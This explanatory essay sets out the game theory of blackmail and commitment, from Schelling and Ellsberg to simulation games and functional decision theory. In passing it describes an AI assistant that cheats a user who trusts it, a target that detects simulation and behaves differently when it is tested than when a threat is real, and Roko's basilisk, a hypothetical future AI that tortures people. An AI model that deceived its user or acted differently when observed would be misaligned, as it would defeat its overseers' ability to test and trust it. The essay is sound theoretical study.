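# Why refuse blackmail? Threats between agents that can predict each other

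## What is a blackmail threat, and when does paying look rational?

In everyday speech, blackmail is a demand for money backed by a threat to reveal a secret. Game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on what other people choose, often use the word for any demand backed by a threat that would leave the threatener worse off if carried out. This includes a kidnapper's ransom note, a robber's note to a bank teller, and an ultimatum from one government to another. The blackmailer makes the demand, and the target must give in or refuse. Whether the target should give in is an old question in game theory and in decision theory, the study of what makes a choice rational.

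By definition, a blackmailer would be worse off carrying out the threat. Blackmail therefore resembles the union's threat in a contrast the economist Thomas Schelling drew in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). A union that threatens a costly strike over a few cents an hour would rather not strike, even after the employer refuses, whereas a firm that promises to match a competitor's price cut may only be describing what would be in its interest anyway.

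In a numerical example, a blackmailer demands a payment that would leave the blackmailer 20 better off and the target 10 worse off. Carrying out the threat would leave the blackmailer 1 worse off and the target 100 worse off.

| What happens | Blackmailer | Target |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 |
| Threat, and the target pays | +20 | −10 |
| Threat, the target refuses, the blackmailer executes | −1 | −100 |
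| Threat, the target refuses, the blackmailer drops it | 0 | 0 |

The numbers measure how much each party cares about each outcome, and each column has its own scale. Standard game theory never compares one player's numbers with another's, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* explains, so it does not matter that paying raises the blackmailer's number by more than it lowers the target's. A threat also does not have to hurt the target more than the blackmailer. In Schelling's example, a driver threatens to smash another driver's old car with his own new one, and the threat may well work if the other driver believes it.

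An Alignment Forum post, *Extortion and trade negotiations*, lists conditions for extortion that the example meets. The blackmailer does best if the target pays. The target would rather never have been threatened than pay. Carrying out the threat leaves the blackmailer worse off than dropping it or never making it.

### If the blackmailer can still back down

Suppose first that the blackmailer decides whether to carry out the threat only after hearing the target's answer. Game theorists solve such a game by backward induction. They start from the last move and work back to the first, assuming at each step that the player whose turn it is does what is best for themselves from that point on.

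The blackmailer moves last, after the target has refused. Carrying out the threat gives the blackmailer −1 and dropping it gives 0, so the blackmailer drops it. The target can foresee this when deciding whether to pay. Paying gives the target −10 and refusing gives 0, so the target refuses. The blackmailer therefore gets 0 whether or not they make the threat, and even a slight risk of arrest would be reason enough not to make it. The threat is not credible, meaning that the target has no reason to believe the blackmailer will carry it out.

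This result depends on examining every step of the game. Under a weaker test, the players' strategies need only form an equilibrium, in which each is a best response to the other. Suppose the blackmailer plans to threaten and to carry out the threat if refused, and the target plans to pay. The target cannot gain by refusing, which would cost 100, and the blackmailer cannot do better than 20. These plans are therefore an equilibrium, even though the blackmailer would never want to carry out the threat. They pass the weaker test because the target never actually refuses. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how game theorists therefore added a stricter requirement, subgame perfection, under which the plans must also be best responses in every part of the game that play could have reached. The paying equilibrium fails this requirement.

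### If the blackmailer is committed

The blackmailer could instead use an automatic device that will release the damaging files on Friday at noon unless the money arrives, and that nobody can switch off. The payoffs stay the same, but the last row of the table is no longer available. The target must choose between −10 and −100, so it pays. The blackmailer can foresee this and is better off installing the device, since 20 is better than 0. If both reason correctly, the device never releases the files.

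The blackmailer has become richer by giving up an option. Schelling made this the centre of a theory of bargaining, writing that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself" in an essay that became the second chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). According to Fontaine (2024), in *Commitment, Cold War, and the battles of the self*, Schelling was thinking mainly about negotiations over American foreign aid, not military theory, when he developed the idea. The essay had a large influence on game theory. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, notes that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who built much of the modern theory of equilibrium, credited Schelling with first pointing out how much depends on whether a player can make firm commitments.

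Commitment here means fixing one's later behaviour in advance, even if following through then leaves one worse off. One way to do this is with a machine, and the political scientist Dan Reiter includes giving computers the ability to start wars among the methods that Cold War strategists described. Most of Schelling's own methods are more ordinary, such as making a bet. A buyer willing to pay $20,000 for a house can sign an enforceable bet to forfeit $5,000 if the price goes above $16,000. A seller who sees the bet does best to accept $16,000. The blackmailer in the running example can use the same method. A blackmailer who will lose 5 by backing down would rather carry out the threat and lose 1, and any forfeit greater than 1 is enough.

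Schelling also saw that such contracts are weak because whoever holds the bet can release the buyer from it, and the seller may offer them a modest sum to do so. A blackmailer might instead stake their reputation, so that backing down once would undermine every later threat, or delegate the threat to an agent who is paid for carrying out threats and bears none of the consequences. All of these commitments leave the target with what Schelling, borrowing a term from accident law, called the "last clear chance" to avoid the harm.

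The commitment must also be conditional. If the device were going to release the files whatever the target did, paying would only add 10 to a loss of 100, so the target would not pay. The blackmailer must therefore also promise not to release the files if paid. In the running example this promise is mostly credible on its own, because the blackmailer would lose 1 and gain nothing by releasing the files after payment. Promises are harder to make credible in some real cases. Schelling describes a kidnapper who would like to free a prisoner and a prisoner who would gladly promise silence, but neither can find a way to make that promise binding.

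Real commitments rarely bind as completely as the device does. Once a threat has failed, carrying it out serves no purpose, and both parties would like a way to avoid it. A target who sees a loophole will expect the blackmailer to use it, so Schelling advised threateners to tie their threats to visible acts and leave themselves little discretion. He also suggested breaking a large threat into a series of small ones. Carrying out the first few does the blackmailer little harm and shows the target that the rest will follow.

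Targets can commit too, and Schelling described several ways to do it. They can do what a blackmailer would forbid before anyone threatens them, insure themselves against the harm, or make themselves impossible to reach, since a kidnapper can't collect a ransom from a family he can't contact. But Schelling insisted that stubbornness helps only if it is visible before the blackmailer commits. Once a committed threat arrives, "it does no good to be incredulous, or out of town." If each side commits without knowing that the other has, the result is the worst row of the table for both, −1 and −100.

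### How likely does execution have to be?

So far execution has been either certain or out of the question. Usually the target is unsure. Let *p* be the probability that the blackmailer will execute after a refusal. Refusing then gives the target −100 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, which is −100*p* on average. Paying gives −10. The target does better by paying when

−10 > −100*p*, that is, when *p* > 10/100.

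The critical probability is therefore 10%. More generally it is the cost of paying divided by the cost of suffering the threat. (This step needs payoffs that measure attitudes to gambles as well as a ranking of outcomes, but that is how game theorists usually define them.)

Because the threshold is low, a blackmailer does not need an infallible device; one that works 15% of the time is enough. Bluffers can profit too. If the target thinks that one blackmailer in five is truly committed but cannot tell which, it does better to pay every time, so the four who would have backed down also collect. But a blackmailer who demands too much will fail, which at *p* = 0.2 means any demand that would leave the target more than 20 worse off.

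The economist Daniel Ellsberg put this threshold at the centre of his work on threats. He introduced the subject in a public lecture in Boston on 10 March 1959, which the RAND Corporation reprinted as *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968). He treated blackmail and deterrence as the same activity, coercion, and drew up a matrix in which the victim resists or complies and the threatener accepts the answer or punishes.

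The mathematician Bill Casselman, in *Daniel Ellsberg and the Science of Extortion*, fills in the victim's side of the matrix with illustrative damages:

| | Victim resists | Victim complies |
|---|---|---|
| Threatener accepts | 0 | 20 |
| Threatener punishes | 100 | 20 |

Here the critical probability is 20/100, or one in five. Ellsberg called this the "critical risk". In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960), he applied the term to nuclear strategy, for the probability of an American first strike at which Soviet leaders would be indifferent between striking and waiting.

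The lecture's main example is a robbery from December 1958. A woman passed a New York bank teller a note saying that the glass in front of her held acid, that she would throw it in his face, and that she had two men with her. The teller handed over $3,420. By backward induction he could have refused, since throwing acid would have gained her nothing except a longer prison sentence. But the columnist Tim Harford, in InvestSMART's *The art of blackmail* (2013), points out that the money was not the teller's own. If acid in the face would have been 100 times as bad for him as handing over the money, then any chance above 1% that she would throw it was enough to make him comply. When police arrested the woman during a later attempt, her glass held tap water. Banks eventually installed locks and other systems that tellers could not override, so tellers could no longer decide to pay.

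The blackmailer's task is to push the target's estimate of *p* above the threshold, even though punishing is costly and therefore hard to believe in. Ellsberg named four ways to do it:

- The blackmailer can bind themselves irrevocably, as with the automatic device.
- They can put up a forfeit that they will lose by backing down.
- They can leave the target unsure what it would be rational for the blackmailer to do. A target who suspects that the blackmailer might actually gain from executing cannot rely on backward induction.
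- They can seem irrational, or be irrational.

Ellsberg did not think the arithmetic settled much in practice, because the payoffs and probabilities are one person's guesses about another. He concluded that successful blackmail is an art that logic cannot fully capture. That seems right as a warning against precise forecasts, but paying can still be the better choice even when the target thinks the blackmailer is probably bluffing.

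### The best act and the best policy

All of this reasoning is about which act, paying or refusing, will turn out better for the target once the threat has arrived. One can also ask which policy is best to have, where a policy is a rule fixed in advance for every situation. "Rational" can describe either the act or the policy, and much of the disagreement about blackmail comes from switching between the two meanings.

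In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines two people on a desert island, neither of whom can hide their intentions. One tries to enslave the other by repeatedly threatening to set off a bomb. The other can stay free only by becoming someone who ignores threats, and does so. Then, in a momentary lapse, the bomber threatens to kill them both unless the other hands over a coconut. Parfit holds that it was rational to become someone who ignores threats, but that it would still be irrational to refuse the coconut.

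Parfit was arguing against David Gauthier, who held that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that is rational to have. Gauthier at first accepted that refusing to hand over the coconut would be rational. He later added the condition that the person must still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made their life go better. Parfit replied by supposing that ignoring threats had saved the islander's life some years before. The islander then meets the new condition, so Gauthier's view still implies that it is rational to die over a coconut. Parfit thought this plainly wrong. He could see some sense in keeping a promise out of loyalty to a past commitment, but no comparable reason to go on ignoring threats when doing so means death.

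Backward induction builds in Parfit's view, since it assumes that every player will choose the best act at every step. Suppose the blackmailer can install the device but never does, and the target would refuse to pay even if it were installed. These plans are an equilibrium. Installing the device would give the blackmailer −1 instead of 0, and the target, who never faces a threat, would gain nothing by changing plans. Subgame perfection rules this equilibrium out because a target who did face the device would do 90 worse by refusing than by paying. It thus excludes the target's refusal on the same grounds on which it earlier excluded the blackmailer's threat.

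A target choosing a policy would make a different calculation. Suppose that someone who always pays receives one threat a year and pays 10 each time. Someone who always refuses receives a threat in a given year with probability *r*, and the blackmailer always carries it out. The refuser then loses 100*r* a year on average, so refusing is the better policy whenever *r* is below 10%. The threshold is the same as before, but it now applies to the chance of receiving a threat, whereas *p* was the chance that a threat, once made, would be carried out. A target who is certain that the device in front of them will fire can therefore do better by paying today, even though they would have lost less over the years with a policy of refusal. How small *r* can be depends on how much the blackmailer knows about the target before deciding whether to make a threat.

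## Why would a correct prediction of refusal make the threat pointless?

A policy of refusing blackmail doesn't harm the target when nobody threatens it. Whether blackmailers leave refusers alone depends on whether they can recognise them beforehand. The central argument for refusing starts with the case where they can.

Suppose the target refuses every threat, whatever the blackmailer threatens to do. Suppose too that the blackmailer can simulate the target, which means working out what it will do by running or reasoning through its decision procedure. The argument then has four steps:

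1. Before making a threat, the blackmailer simulates the target's response to it.
2. The simulation ends in refusal, and so does the simulation of every other threat the blackmailer might try.
3. Installing the automatic device would therefore end in execution and give the blackmailer −1, whereas leaving the target alone gives 0.
4. The blackmailer leaves the target alone, and the target loses nothing.

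If the target would pay, the simulation ends in payment instead, so the blackmailer installs the device and gains 20, while the target loses 10. The two targets differ only in what they would do if threatened, and the one that would refuse is never threatened.

The philosophical essay *On Functional Decision Theory* gives a similar example. Stormy can blackmail Donald, and it is in her interest to do so because a rational Donald would pay the hush money. An irrational Donald would expose her instead, even though that would hurt him more than paying. If Stormy knew he would do this, she would leave him alone, and Donald would then be better off for being irrational. The essay calls the refusal irrational, which is a judgment of the act and not the policy, but Stormy would be deterred however the refusal is described.

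The argument has four premises:

- The prediction is accurate. A blackmailer who wrongly expects payment will install the device, and the parties end up with −1 and −100.
- The blackmailer is selective, meaning that they threaten only targets they expect to pay. An indiscriminate blackmailer would see the refusal coming and go ahead anyway.
- The refusal does not bend. If the target would refuse when 100 is at stake but pay when 1,000 is, the simulation will reveal that too, and the blackmailer will make the larger threat.
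- Both parties know all this.

The threat is pointless if the prediction is accurate, the blackmailer threatens only targets it expects to pay, and the target refuses firmly. The parties' knowledge matters because it gives the target a reason to adopt a policy of refusing. Someone held up in an alley has little evidence that the mugger predicted their response, or would have stayed away after predicting a refusal. Refusing firmly is also hard, because a target facing a device that is already running would do better by paying. Whether it should still refuse at that point is a separate question.

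### How likely does refusal have to be?

Few blackmailers can be certain of the answer they will get. Let *q* be the probability that the target refuses, and suppose the device always carries out the threat after a refusal. Threatening then gives the blackmailer 20 with probability 1 − *q* and −1 with probability *q*. Making no threat gives 0, so threatening pays when

20(1 − *q*) − *q* > 0, that is, when *q* < 20/21.

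The probability of refusal must therefore be at least 20/21, or about 95%, to deter the blackmailer. In general, the threshold is G/(G + L), where G is what the blackmailer gains if the target pays and L is what the blackmailer loses by carrying out the threat.

The threshold is high because a failed threat costs this blackmailer so little. If one of 21 targets pays, the 20 the blackmailer receives covers the cost of carrying out the threat against the other 20, at 1 each. If two pay, the blackmailer makes a profit, and the 19 refusers lose 100 each. Refusing doesn't protect a target whom the blackmailer can't tell apart from the others. Raising the blackmailer's costs lowers the threshold considerably. If the risk of arrest adds 5 to the cost of making each threat, the threshold falls to 15/21, about 71%. If instead carrying out a threat costs 20 rather than 1, it falls to 50%.

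A blackmailer has reason to spare the targets it expects to refuse only if its predictions are very accurate. Suppose half of all targets would refuse and the blackmailer predicts each target's answer with 90% accuracy. One in ten of the targets it expects to refuse will then pay. If the blackmailer gains 20 when a target pays and loses 1 when a target refuses, threatening one of these targets gains it 20 × 0.1 − 1 × 0.9 = 1.1 on average, so it does better by threatening everyone.

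*Stabilizing Unstable Outcomes in Prediction Games* (Brams and Kilgour, 2017) analyses games in which one player predicts the other's choice with a known accuracy and always acts on the prediction. If the blackmailer in the running example does this, a target who would refuse receives a threat only when the prediction is wrong, and one who would pay receives a threat only when it is right. If the accuracy is *a*, the refuser loses 100(1 − *a*) on average and the payer loses 10*a*, so refusing is the better policy when *a* is above 10/11, or about 91%.

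That accuracy is lower than the blackmailer's own threshold, and between the two, the target's case for refusing depends on the assumption that the blackmailer always acts on the prediction. With 92% accuracy and equal numbers of payers and refusers, the target would do better by refusing if the blackmailer followed the predictions. But threatening a predicted refuser would still earn this blackmailer 0.68 on average, so the blackmailer has no reason to follow them.

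### A game in which one player can look

So far we have assumed that the blackmailer always simulates the target. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) let a player choose whether to simulate the other, and reduce that player's payoff for doing so. They have in mind AI agents, whose source code another party might be able to run, but the mathematics applies to any player who can predict another.

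The main example is about trust. Alice could let a company's AI assistant invest her $100,000. If the company cooperates, they split a profit of $50,000, and if it cheats, it takes everything. Alice expects it to cheat and keeps her money in the bank. Now suppose she can pay a programmer $7,000 to run the AI's code and find out what it will do. This creates a new equilibrium in which Alice simulates the AI five times in six and otherwise trusts it blindly, and the company cheats 7% of the time. On average Alice gains $16,250 and the company $25,000, so the ability to simulate helps both sides.

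A simulation game is a two-player game in which one player can choose to simulate the other before moving. Simulating reduces that player's payoff by *c* and reveals exactly what the other will do, including the result of any random choice, so the player can then play a best response. The other player cannot tell whether it has been simulated.

In the running example, the blackmailer is the one who can simulate the target, or "look". The target chooses a policy, and the blackmailer chooses among three options. The blackmailer's payoff is listed first.

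| | Target would pay | Target would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Threaten without looking | +20, −10 | −1, −100 |
| Make no threat | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Look, then threaten only a payer | 20 − *c*, −10 | −*c*, 0 |

Suppose first that someone pays the blackmailer to look, so that *c* is negative. Looking then beats both other options whatever the target does, since 20 − *c* is more than 20 and −*c* is more than 0. Proposition 7 in the paper proves this for every simulation game. The target knows that the blackmailer will look, so it is choosing between −10 for paying and 0 for refusing. It refuses, and the blackmailer makes no threat. The central argument holds exactly in this case, because the target in effect moves first, by fixing a policy that the blackmailer sees and responds to.

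At the opposite extreme, also covered by Proposition 7, the simulator never looks if looking would lower their payoff by more than the gap between their best possible result and the result they can guarantee themselves. The game then has the same equilibria as before. In the running example, that gap is 20.

Between these extremes, where the simulator gives up nothing or a moderate amount of payoff to look, blackmail can survive. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer define the value of information as the simulator's average gain from seeing the other player's actual choice, compared with responding as well as possible to the probabilities of each choice. In Proposition 12, they state that an equilibrium of the original game survives whenever the simulator must give up at least as much payoff to look as the information is worth in that equilibrium.

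In one equilibrium, the blackmailer threatens without looking and the target pays. Because the target is certain to pay, the blackmailer would gain nothing by looking, so this equilibrium survives whatever looking costs, even if it is free. The target would not benefit from switching to refusal, because the blackmailer has not looked and would threaten anyway. The peaceful equilibrium, in which the target always refuses and the blackmailer makes no threat, survives for the same reason. Giving the blackmailer the ability to simulate the target therefore does not determine which of the two equilibria occurs.

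Paying can be better than refusing even if the blackmailer only sometimes threatens without looking at the prediction. Suppose they look nine times in ten and threaten blindly otherwise. A refuser then receives a threat 10% of the time, and at that rate refusing and paying cost the same. If blind threats are more common than that, paying is better.

There is another equilibrium at exactly this balance when looking reduces the blackmailer's payoff by a small amount *c*. The blackmailer looks nine times in ten, and the target refuses with probability *c*. If *c* falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the target refuses 1% of the time instead of 10%, but the blackmailer looks just as often. The target's average loss stays at 10. Kovařík and colleagues show that this pattern is typical of their games: between certain breakpoints, changing the payoff lost by simulating changes the simulated player's behaviour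 but not the simulator's.

When looking is free, the blackmail equilibrium fails a test that game theorists sometimes use to check stability. The test supposes that each player occasionally "trembles", or makes an unintended choice. If a payer might refuse by accident, a blackmailer who can look for free should always do so, because it will sometimes save them 1. But once the blackmailer is sure to look, the target does better by refusing. The same paper proves a general version of this result for games in which the simulator has no single action that is best against everything. The result does not extend to costly looking. If looking has any positive cost, sufficiently rare trembles are not worth checking for, and blackmail passes the test.

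### What if the target refuses only most of the time?

A target that refuses 96% of the time is above the 20/21 threshold. A blackmailer who cannot look expects 20 × 0.04 − 0.96 = −0.16 from threatening it, and so leaves it alone. A blackmailer who can look will learn whether this is one of the 4% of occasions on which the target would pay, and will threaten only on those occasions. Looking is therefore worth 20 × 0.04 = 0.8, so the blackmailer will look if it costs less than that.

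The target's safety depends on what the simulation reveals. In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) study a simulator who learns the probability of each action the other player might take, but not which action that player will take. They prove that every equilibrium of the original game is then still an equilibrium when costly simulation is available. The target who refuses 96% of the time is safe again, because the blackmailer learns only that probability, and a threat with a 96% chance of refusal loses money.

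The 2023 model also assumes that a simulator who sees the other player's choice always plays a best response to it, and so never carries out a threat that isn't credible. The paper acknowledges that this limits where its results apply. The assumption is a strong one for blackmail because it builds selectivity into the game. It rules out a blackmailer who sees that the target will refuse and threatens anyway, as someone who wanted a reputation for ruthlessness might do.

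Simulation also has to show what the target will really do. The target might supply false source code, or change the code after sharing it. It might also recognise when it is being simulated, refuse then, and pay when a threat is real. A blackmailer who ran the simulation would see a refusal and make no threat, while one who threatened blindly would collect 10 from the target. Such a target never loses 100, but a blackmailer who understood the trick would stop trusting simulations and go back to threatening blindly.

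### The advantage of not looking

A blackmailer could lose by being better able to predict its target. Kovařík and colleagues describe a small game, the Commitment Game, in which the same thing happens to a player who can simulate the other. The simulator chooses a row, the other player chooses a column, and each cell lists the simulator's payoff first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
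| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the column player always does better with Left, so the simulator plays Down and gets 2. If the column player knows that the simulator will simulate them, they can expect it to respond to Left with Down, which gives the column player 1, and to Right with Up, which gives them 2. They choose Right, and the simulator gets 1. Free simulation adds this equilibrium, which is worse for the simulator, to the original one, and subsidised simulation leaves only the worse one. The simulator would therefore prefer not to have the ability to simulate, even though using it is optional.

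The political scientist Steven Brams had already described a similar effect in *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves* (1983). He considers Chicken, the game in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. If the first driver can foresee the second driver's choice, and the second driver knows this, the second can drive straight on, and the first, foreseeing this, has to swerve. The result requires both the foresight and the second driver's awareness of it. Brams and Kilgour note that the paradox occurs in six of the games in which two players each have two strategies and neither player is indifferent between any outcomes. All six have two equilibria in which neither player randomises, and the running example also has two main equilibria of this kind.

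An agent can exploit a good predictor without being clever. The forum post *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes a game that Slepnev described in 2011. A human and an agent that can fully simulate the human each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each receives the number of dollars they wrote, and otherwise both get nothing. The human can't simulate the agent, but knows that it predicts very well and will respond sensibly to whatever it foresees. That is enough for the human to write 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1.

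Economists reached a related conclusion while studying firms that commit to a level of output before their rivals choose. The target of blackmail is like the firm that commits, and the blackmailer is like the rival, who may or may not observe the commitment. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014) review the results in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*. Vardy showed in 2004 that if observing the first mover costs anything at all, commitment loses all its value in every equilibrium where neither player randomises. The second mover already knows what to expect and won't pay to confirm it, so the first mover gains nothing by doing something different. *The Fragility of Commitment* extends this to many standard games, where payoffs are the same as when nobody can see the first mover's action.

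Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer think commitment can still have value in practice. The result requires the second mover to have no doubt about what the first mover has done, and real people nearly always have some doubt, which gives them a reason to look. *The Fragility of Commitment* likewise finds that commitment regains its value if the players are not fully rational.

How much this helps a refuser depends on how much the blackmailer loses by carrying out a failed threat. In the running example that loss is 1, so if the blackmailer would otherwise threaten blindly, looking is worth *q* × 1, where *q* is the chance of refusal. With a 2% chance of refusal, that is only 0.02. The value peaks at about 0.95, when *q* is 20/21 and refusal is just likely enough to deter a blind threat, so this blackmailer would never give up more than that to look, even with 20 at stake. If the blackmailer lost 10 by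 carrying out the threat, a 2% chance of refusal would make looking worth 0.2. Doubt gives blackmailers a reason to look, but a weak one if they lose little by carrying out threats, and those blackmailers are also the hardest to deter by refusing.

Knowing more does not in itself hurt the blackmailer. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer give an example with two firms in which the second mover earns 6 if she cannot see the first mover's choice and 2 if she can. They point out that she earns less because her rival knows she can see. A blackmailer who could predict targets' responses in secret would lose nothing by it, and would avoid wasting threats on those who refuse. A blackmailer known to be a good predictor would like to convince targets that it makes its threats before predicting their responses. *The Commitment Races problem*, another forum post, describes how agents have a motive to commit early,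 before thinking any further, when others can observe their reasoning and act on it.

This limits the central argument. Refusing protects a target from blackmailers who look, so the target can count on that protection only if it is confident that blackmailers will look. With the running example's numbers, blackmailers who look must outnumber those who threaten blindly by more than nine to one.

### Blackmailers who exist only in the imagination

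Some people have worried about a blackmailer who has not made a threat and may never exist. The best-known case is Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment that Roko posted in 2010 on LessWrong, a community blog whose users have a strong interest in decision theory. Roko argued that a powerful future AI agent would have an incentive to torture people who had imagined it but had not helped to create it. The threat was supposed to work without being sent, because people could foresee the punishment by reasoning about the agent.

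LessWrong's *Roko's basilisk* records that most users rejected the argument, mainly because they thought the agent would gain nothing by carrying out its threat. By the time it existed, people would already have helped or not helped, and torturing them would only use up resources. Some decision theories allow an agent to carry out a threat or promise of this kind if its choice is correlated with the choice of someone who predicted it. But Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the site and proposed one of those theories, pointed out that a blackmailer would much rather have people believe the threat and then not carry it out. To rule out a bluff, the target would need very detailed knowledge of the agent, and Yudkowsky doubted that anyone on Earth had it. He advised people to "ignore all attempts at acausal blackmail", where "acausal" means that the parties influence each other only by reasoning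 about one another.

The case for refusal is stronger against an imagined blackmailer than a real one. A real blackmailer can install the device without first predicting the target's response, so the target can face a threat whatever its policy. But the target learns of an imagined blackmailer's threat only by working out what the blackmailer would do, and if the blackmailer is selective, that depends on how the target would respond. A selective blackmailer gains nothing by threatening a target that would refuse, so such a target will find no threat if it imagines the blackmailer correctly.

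Being able to imagine an indiscriminate blackmailer, who punishes refusers even after predicting that they would refuse, is no evidence that such an agent exists or ever will. The target can just as easily imagine an agent that punishes people for paying. Paying could make sense only if the target had some independent reason to expect the first agent and not the second.

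## Should the target still refuse once the threat has arrived?

A selective blackmailer who never made mistakes would never threaten a target who was going to refuse. Real predictors make mistakes, so a refuser may still receive a threat. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a case called Mechanical Blackmail that focuses on the target's choice after the threat has arrived.

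A blackmailer has information that incriminates both herself and the target. She has written a program that will publish it, which would cost each of them $1,000,000. Once the program starts, only a payment of $1,000 from the target within 24 hours can stop it. She wants the money but not the exposure, so she starts the program only if she predicts that the target will pay, and her predictions are perfect. The program sends the target a letter when it starts. Should the target pay after receiving the letter?

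The case is a simpler version of Counterfactual Blackmail, from *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015). In that case, a researcher has the source code of an AI agent that plays the stock market. The researcher can release a virus that will crash the market, costing both of them at least $150 million, unless the agent wires $100 million within a day. Refusing looks much stranger in Mechanical Blackmail, where the demand is a thousandth of the damage rather than two thirds.

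In Mechanical Blackmail, unlike in the running example, carrying out the threat hurts the blackmailer as much as the target. She gains $1,000 if the target pays and loses $1,000,000 if it refuses, so even a 0.1% chance of refusal deters her. The blackmailer in the running example, who loses only 1, goes ahead unless refusal is at least 95% likely.

### What the three theories advise

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent judges each act by what it would cause. The program is already running, and the target can't change that now. Paying will cost $1,000 and refusing will cost $1,000,000, so a CDT agent pays.

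An agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the act that would be the best news. The target already knows from the letter that it is being blackmailed, so its choice gives it no further news about that. News that it had paid would mean a loss of $1,000, and news that it had refused would mean a loss of $1,000,000, so an EDT agent pays too.

Yudkowsky and Soares propose a third theory, functional decision theory (FDT). An FDT agent asks which output of its decision procedure would have the best results, counting every place where someone runs or predicts that procedure. They compare an agent and its predictor to two working calculators on opposite sides of the world. Neither affects the other, but if both add the same numbers, they show the same answer. An FDT agent holding the letter therefore compares two hypotheticals:

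- If its procedure outputs "pay", the blackmailer predicted payment and ran the program, and the target loses $1,000.
- If its procedure outputs "refuse", the blackmailer predicted refusal and never ran the program, and the target loses nothing.

In the running example, an FDT agent refuses because it compares −10 for paying with 0 for refusing. CDT and EDT agents pay because they expect −100 for refusing.

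The obvious difficulty is that the target is holding a letter that would not exist in the second hypothetical. The formulas show how FDT allows for this. Let *V* be the value of the outcome, *x* what the agent has observed, and *a* the act it is considering, and let E stand for the average to expect. Leaving out the agent's model of the world, each theory recommends the act that maximises one of these:

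- EDT: E(*V* | *x*, *a*)
- CDT: E(*V* | *x*, do(*a*))
- FDT: E(*V* | do(FDT(*x*) = *a*))

The vertical bar means "given", and "do" means changing one thing, along with whatever depends on it, while holding everything else fixed. In the first two formulas, *x* stands on its own after the bar, so the agent considers only situations in which the letter has arrived. In the third, *x* appears only inside the procedure, where it specifies that the agent is choosing the output for a target with a letter. The agent still considers situations in which no letter comes.

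Soares and Fallenstein separate two ideas. The first is to choose a whole policy before taking account of what one has observed. The second is to treat the choice as fixing the output of one's decision procedure everywhere, including in a predictor's model of it. A CDT agent that adopted only the first idea would refuse in Counterfactual Blackmail, but it would still pay a blackmailer who had studied it before it chose its policy.

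### When the blackmailer makes mistakes

A refuser can receive the letter only if the blackmailer's predictions sometimes fail. Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that she has a 0.09% chance of wrongly expecting a refuser to pay. If the target's procedure outputs "pay", she always blackmails it and it loses $1,000. If the output is "refuse", she blackmails it 0.09% of the time, and the average loss is 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900. An FDT agent therefore refuses, even with the letter in its hand, when it knows that the blackmailer has made a rare mistake and that refusing will now cost it $1,000,000.

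The two policies cost the same when the error rate is 1,000/1,000,000, or 0.1%. Yudkowsky and Soares write that an FDT agent would pay if the error rate were 0.011%, but that must be a slip, probably for 0.11%. Refusing costs only $110 on average at 0.011%, much less than the $1,000 payment, but it costs $1,100 at 0.11%, so the agent would pay.

So FDT does not recommend refusing every threat. With the running example's payoffs, an FDT agent refuses only if the blackmailer mistakenly threatens fewer than one refuser in ten, and a blackmailer may not be that accurate. In Mechanical Blackmail, mistakes are expensive for the blackmailer. If she faces 10,000 payers and 10,000 refusers with an error rate of 0.11%, she collects $10 million from the payers and loses $11 million on the eleven refusers she threatens by mistake. The blackmailer in the running example loses little from a failed threat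 and so has little reason to avoid mistakes. An FDT agent who knew this would often pay.

Whether an FDT agent refuses also depends on how the blackmailer makes her predictions. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts a large sum in a closed box only if it expects you to take that box alone and leave a smaller sum in a second one. CDT agents take both boxes, because the money is either already in the closed box or not. FDT agents usually take only the closed box. A critical LessWrong essay, *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, points out that they would take both if the predictor went by something that merely correlates with the choice, such as whether their professor took both. Many human blackmailers have little to go on besides traits such as the target's age or wealth. By the same reasoning, an FDT agent would pay a blackmailer who guessed from these traits, because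 a different output from its procedure would not have changed the guess.

### A letter that only looks like blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares also discuss XOR Blackmail, named after the logic term for "exactly one of the two". It is easy to confuse with Mechanical Blackmail, but the three theories split differently on it.

The target has heard a rumour that its house has termites, which would cost it $1,000,000. A predictor known for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts whether the target would pay $1,000 if it received a certain letter. The predictor sends the letter only if either the house has no termites and the target will pay, or the house has termites and the target will not pay. The letter explains all this. Should the target pay if it receives the letter?

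An EDT agent pays because, given the letter, paying would be a sure sign that the house is free of termites, and refusing would be a sure sign that it is infested. A CDT agent refuses because the termites are either there or not, and paying $1,000 will not remove them. An FDT agent also refuses, because in its hypotheticals its output affects whether the letter comes but not the termites.

Refusing is right here because paying loses more money and has no benefit. Let *p* be the probability of termites. A target that would pay loses $1,000,000 with probability *p*, in which case no letter comes, and $1,000 otherwise. A target that would refuse also loses $1,000,000 with probability *p*, but loses nothing otherwise. Paying therefore costs $1,000 × (1 − *p*) more on average.

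Soares says the predictor need not be very good for this to work, in *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent*, an exchange published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which supported the work on FDT. Suppose there is a 50% chance of termites and the predictor is right only 51% of the time. An EDT agent with the letter puts the chance of termites at 49% if it pays and 51% if it refuses. That difference is worth $20,000 to it, so it still pays the $1,000. In the original version by Soares and Fallenstein, Evidential Blackmail, the bad news is a company scandal that has a 0.4% chance of being real and would cost the agent $150 million. An EDT agent pays $100 million in the 99.6% of cases where there is no scandal.

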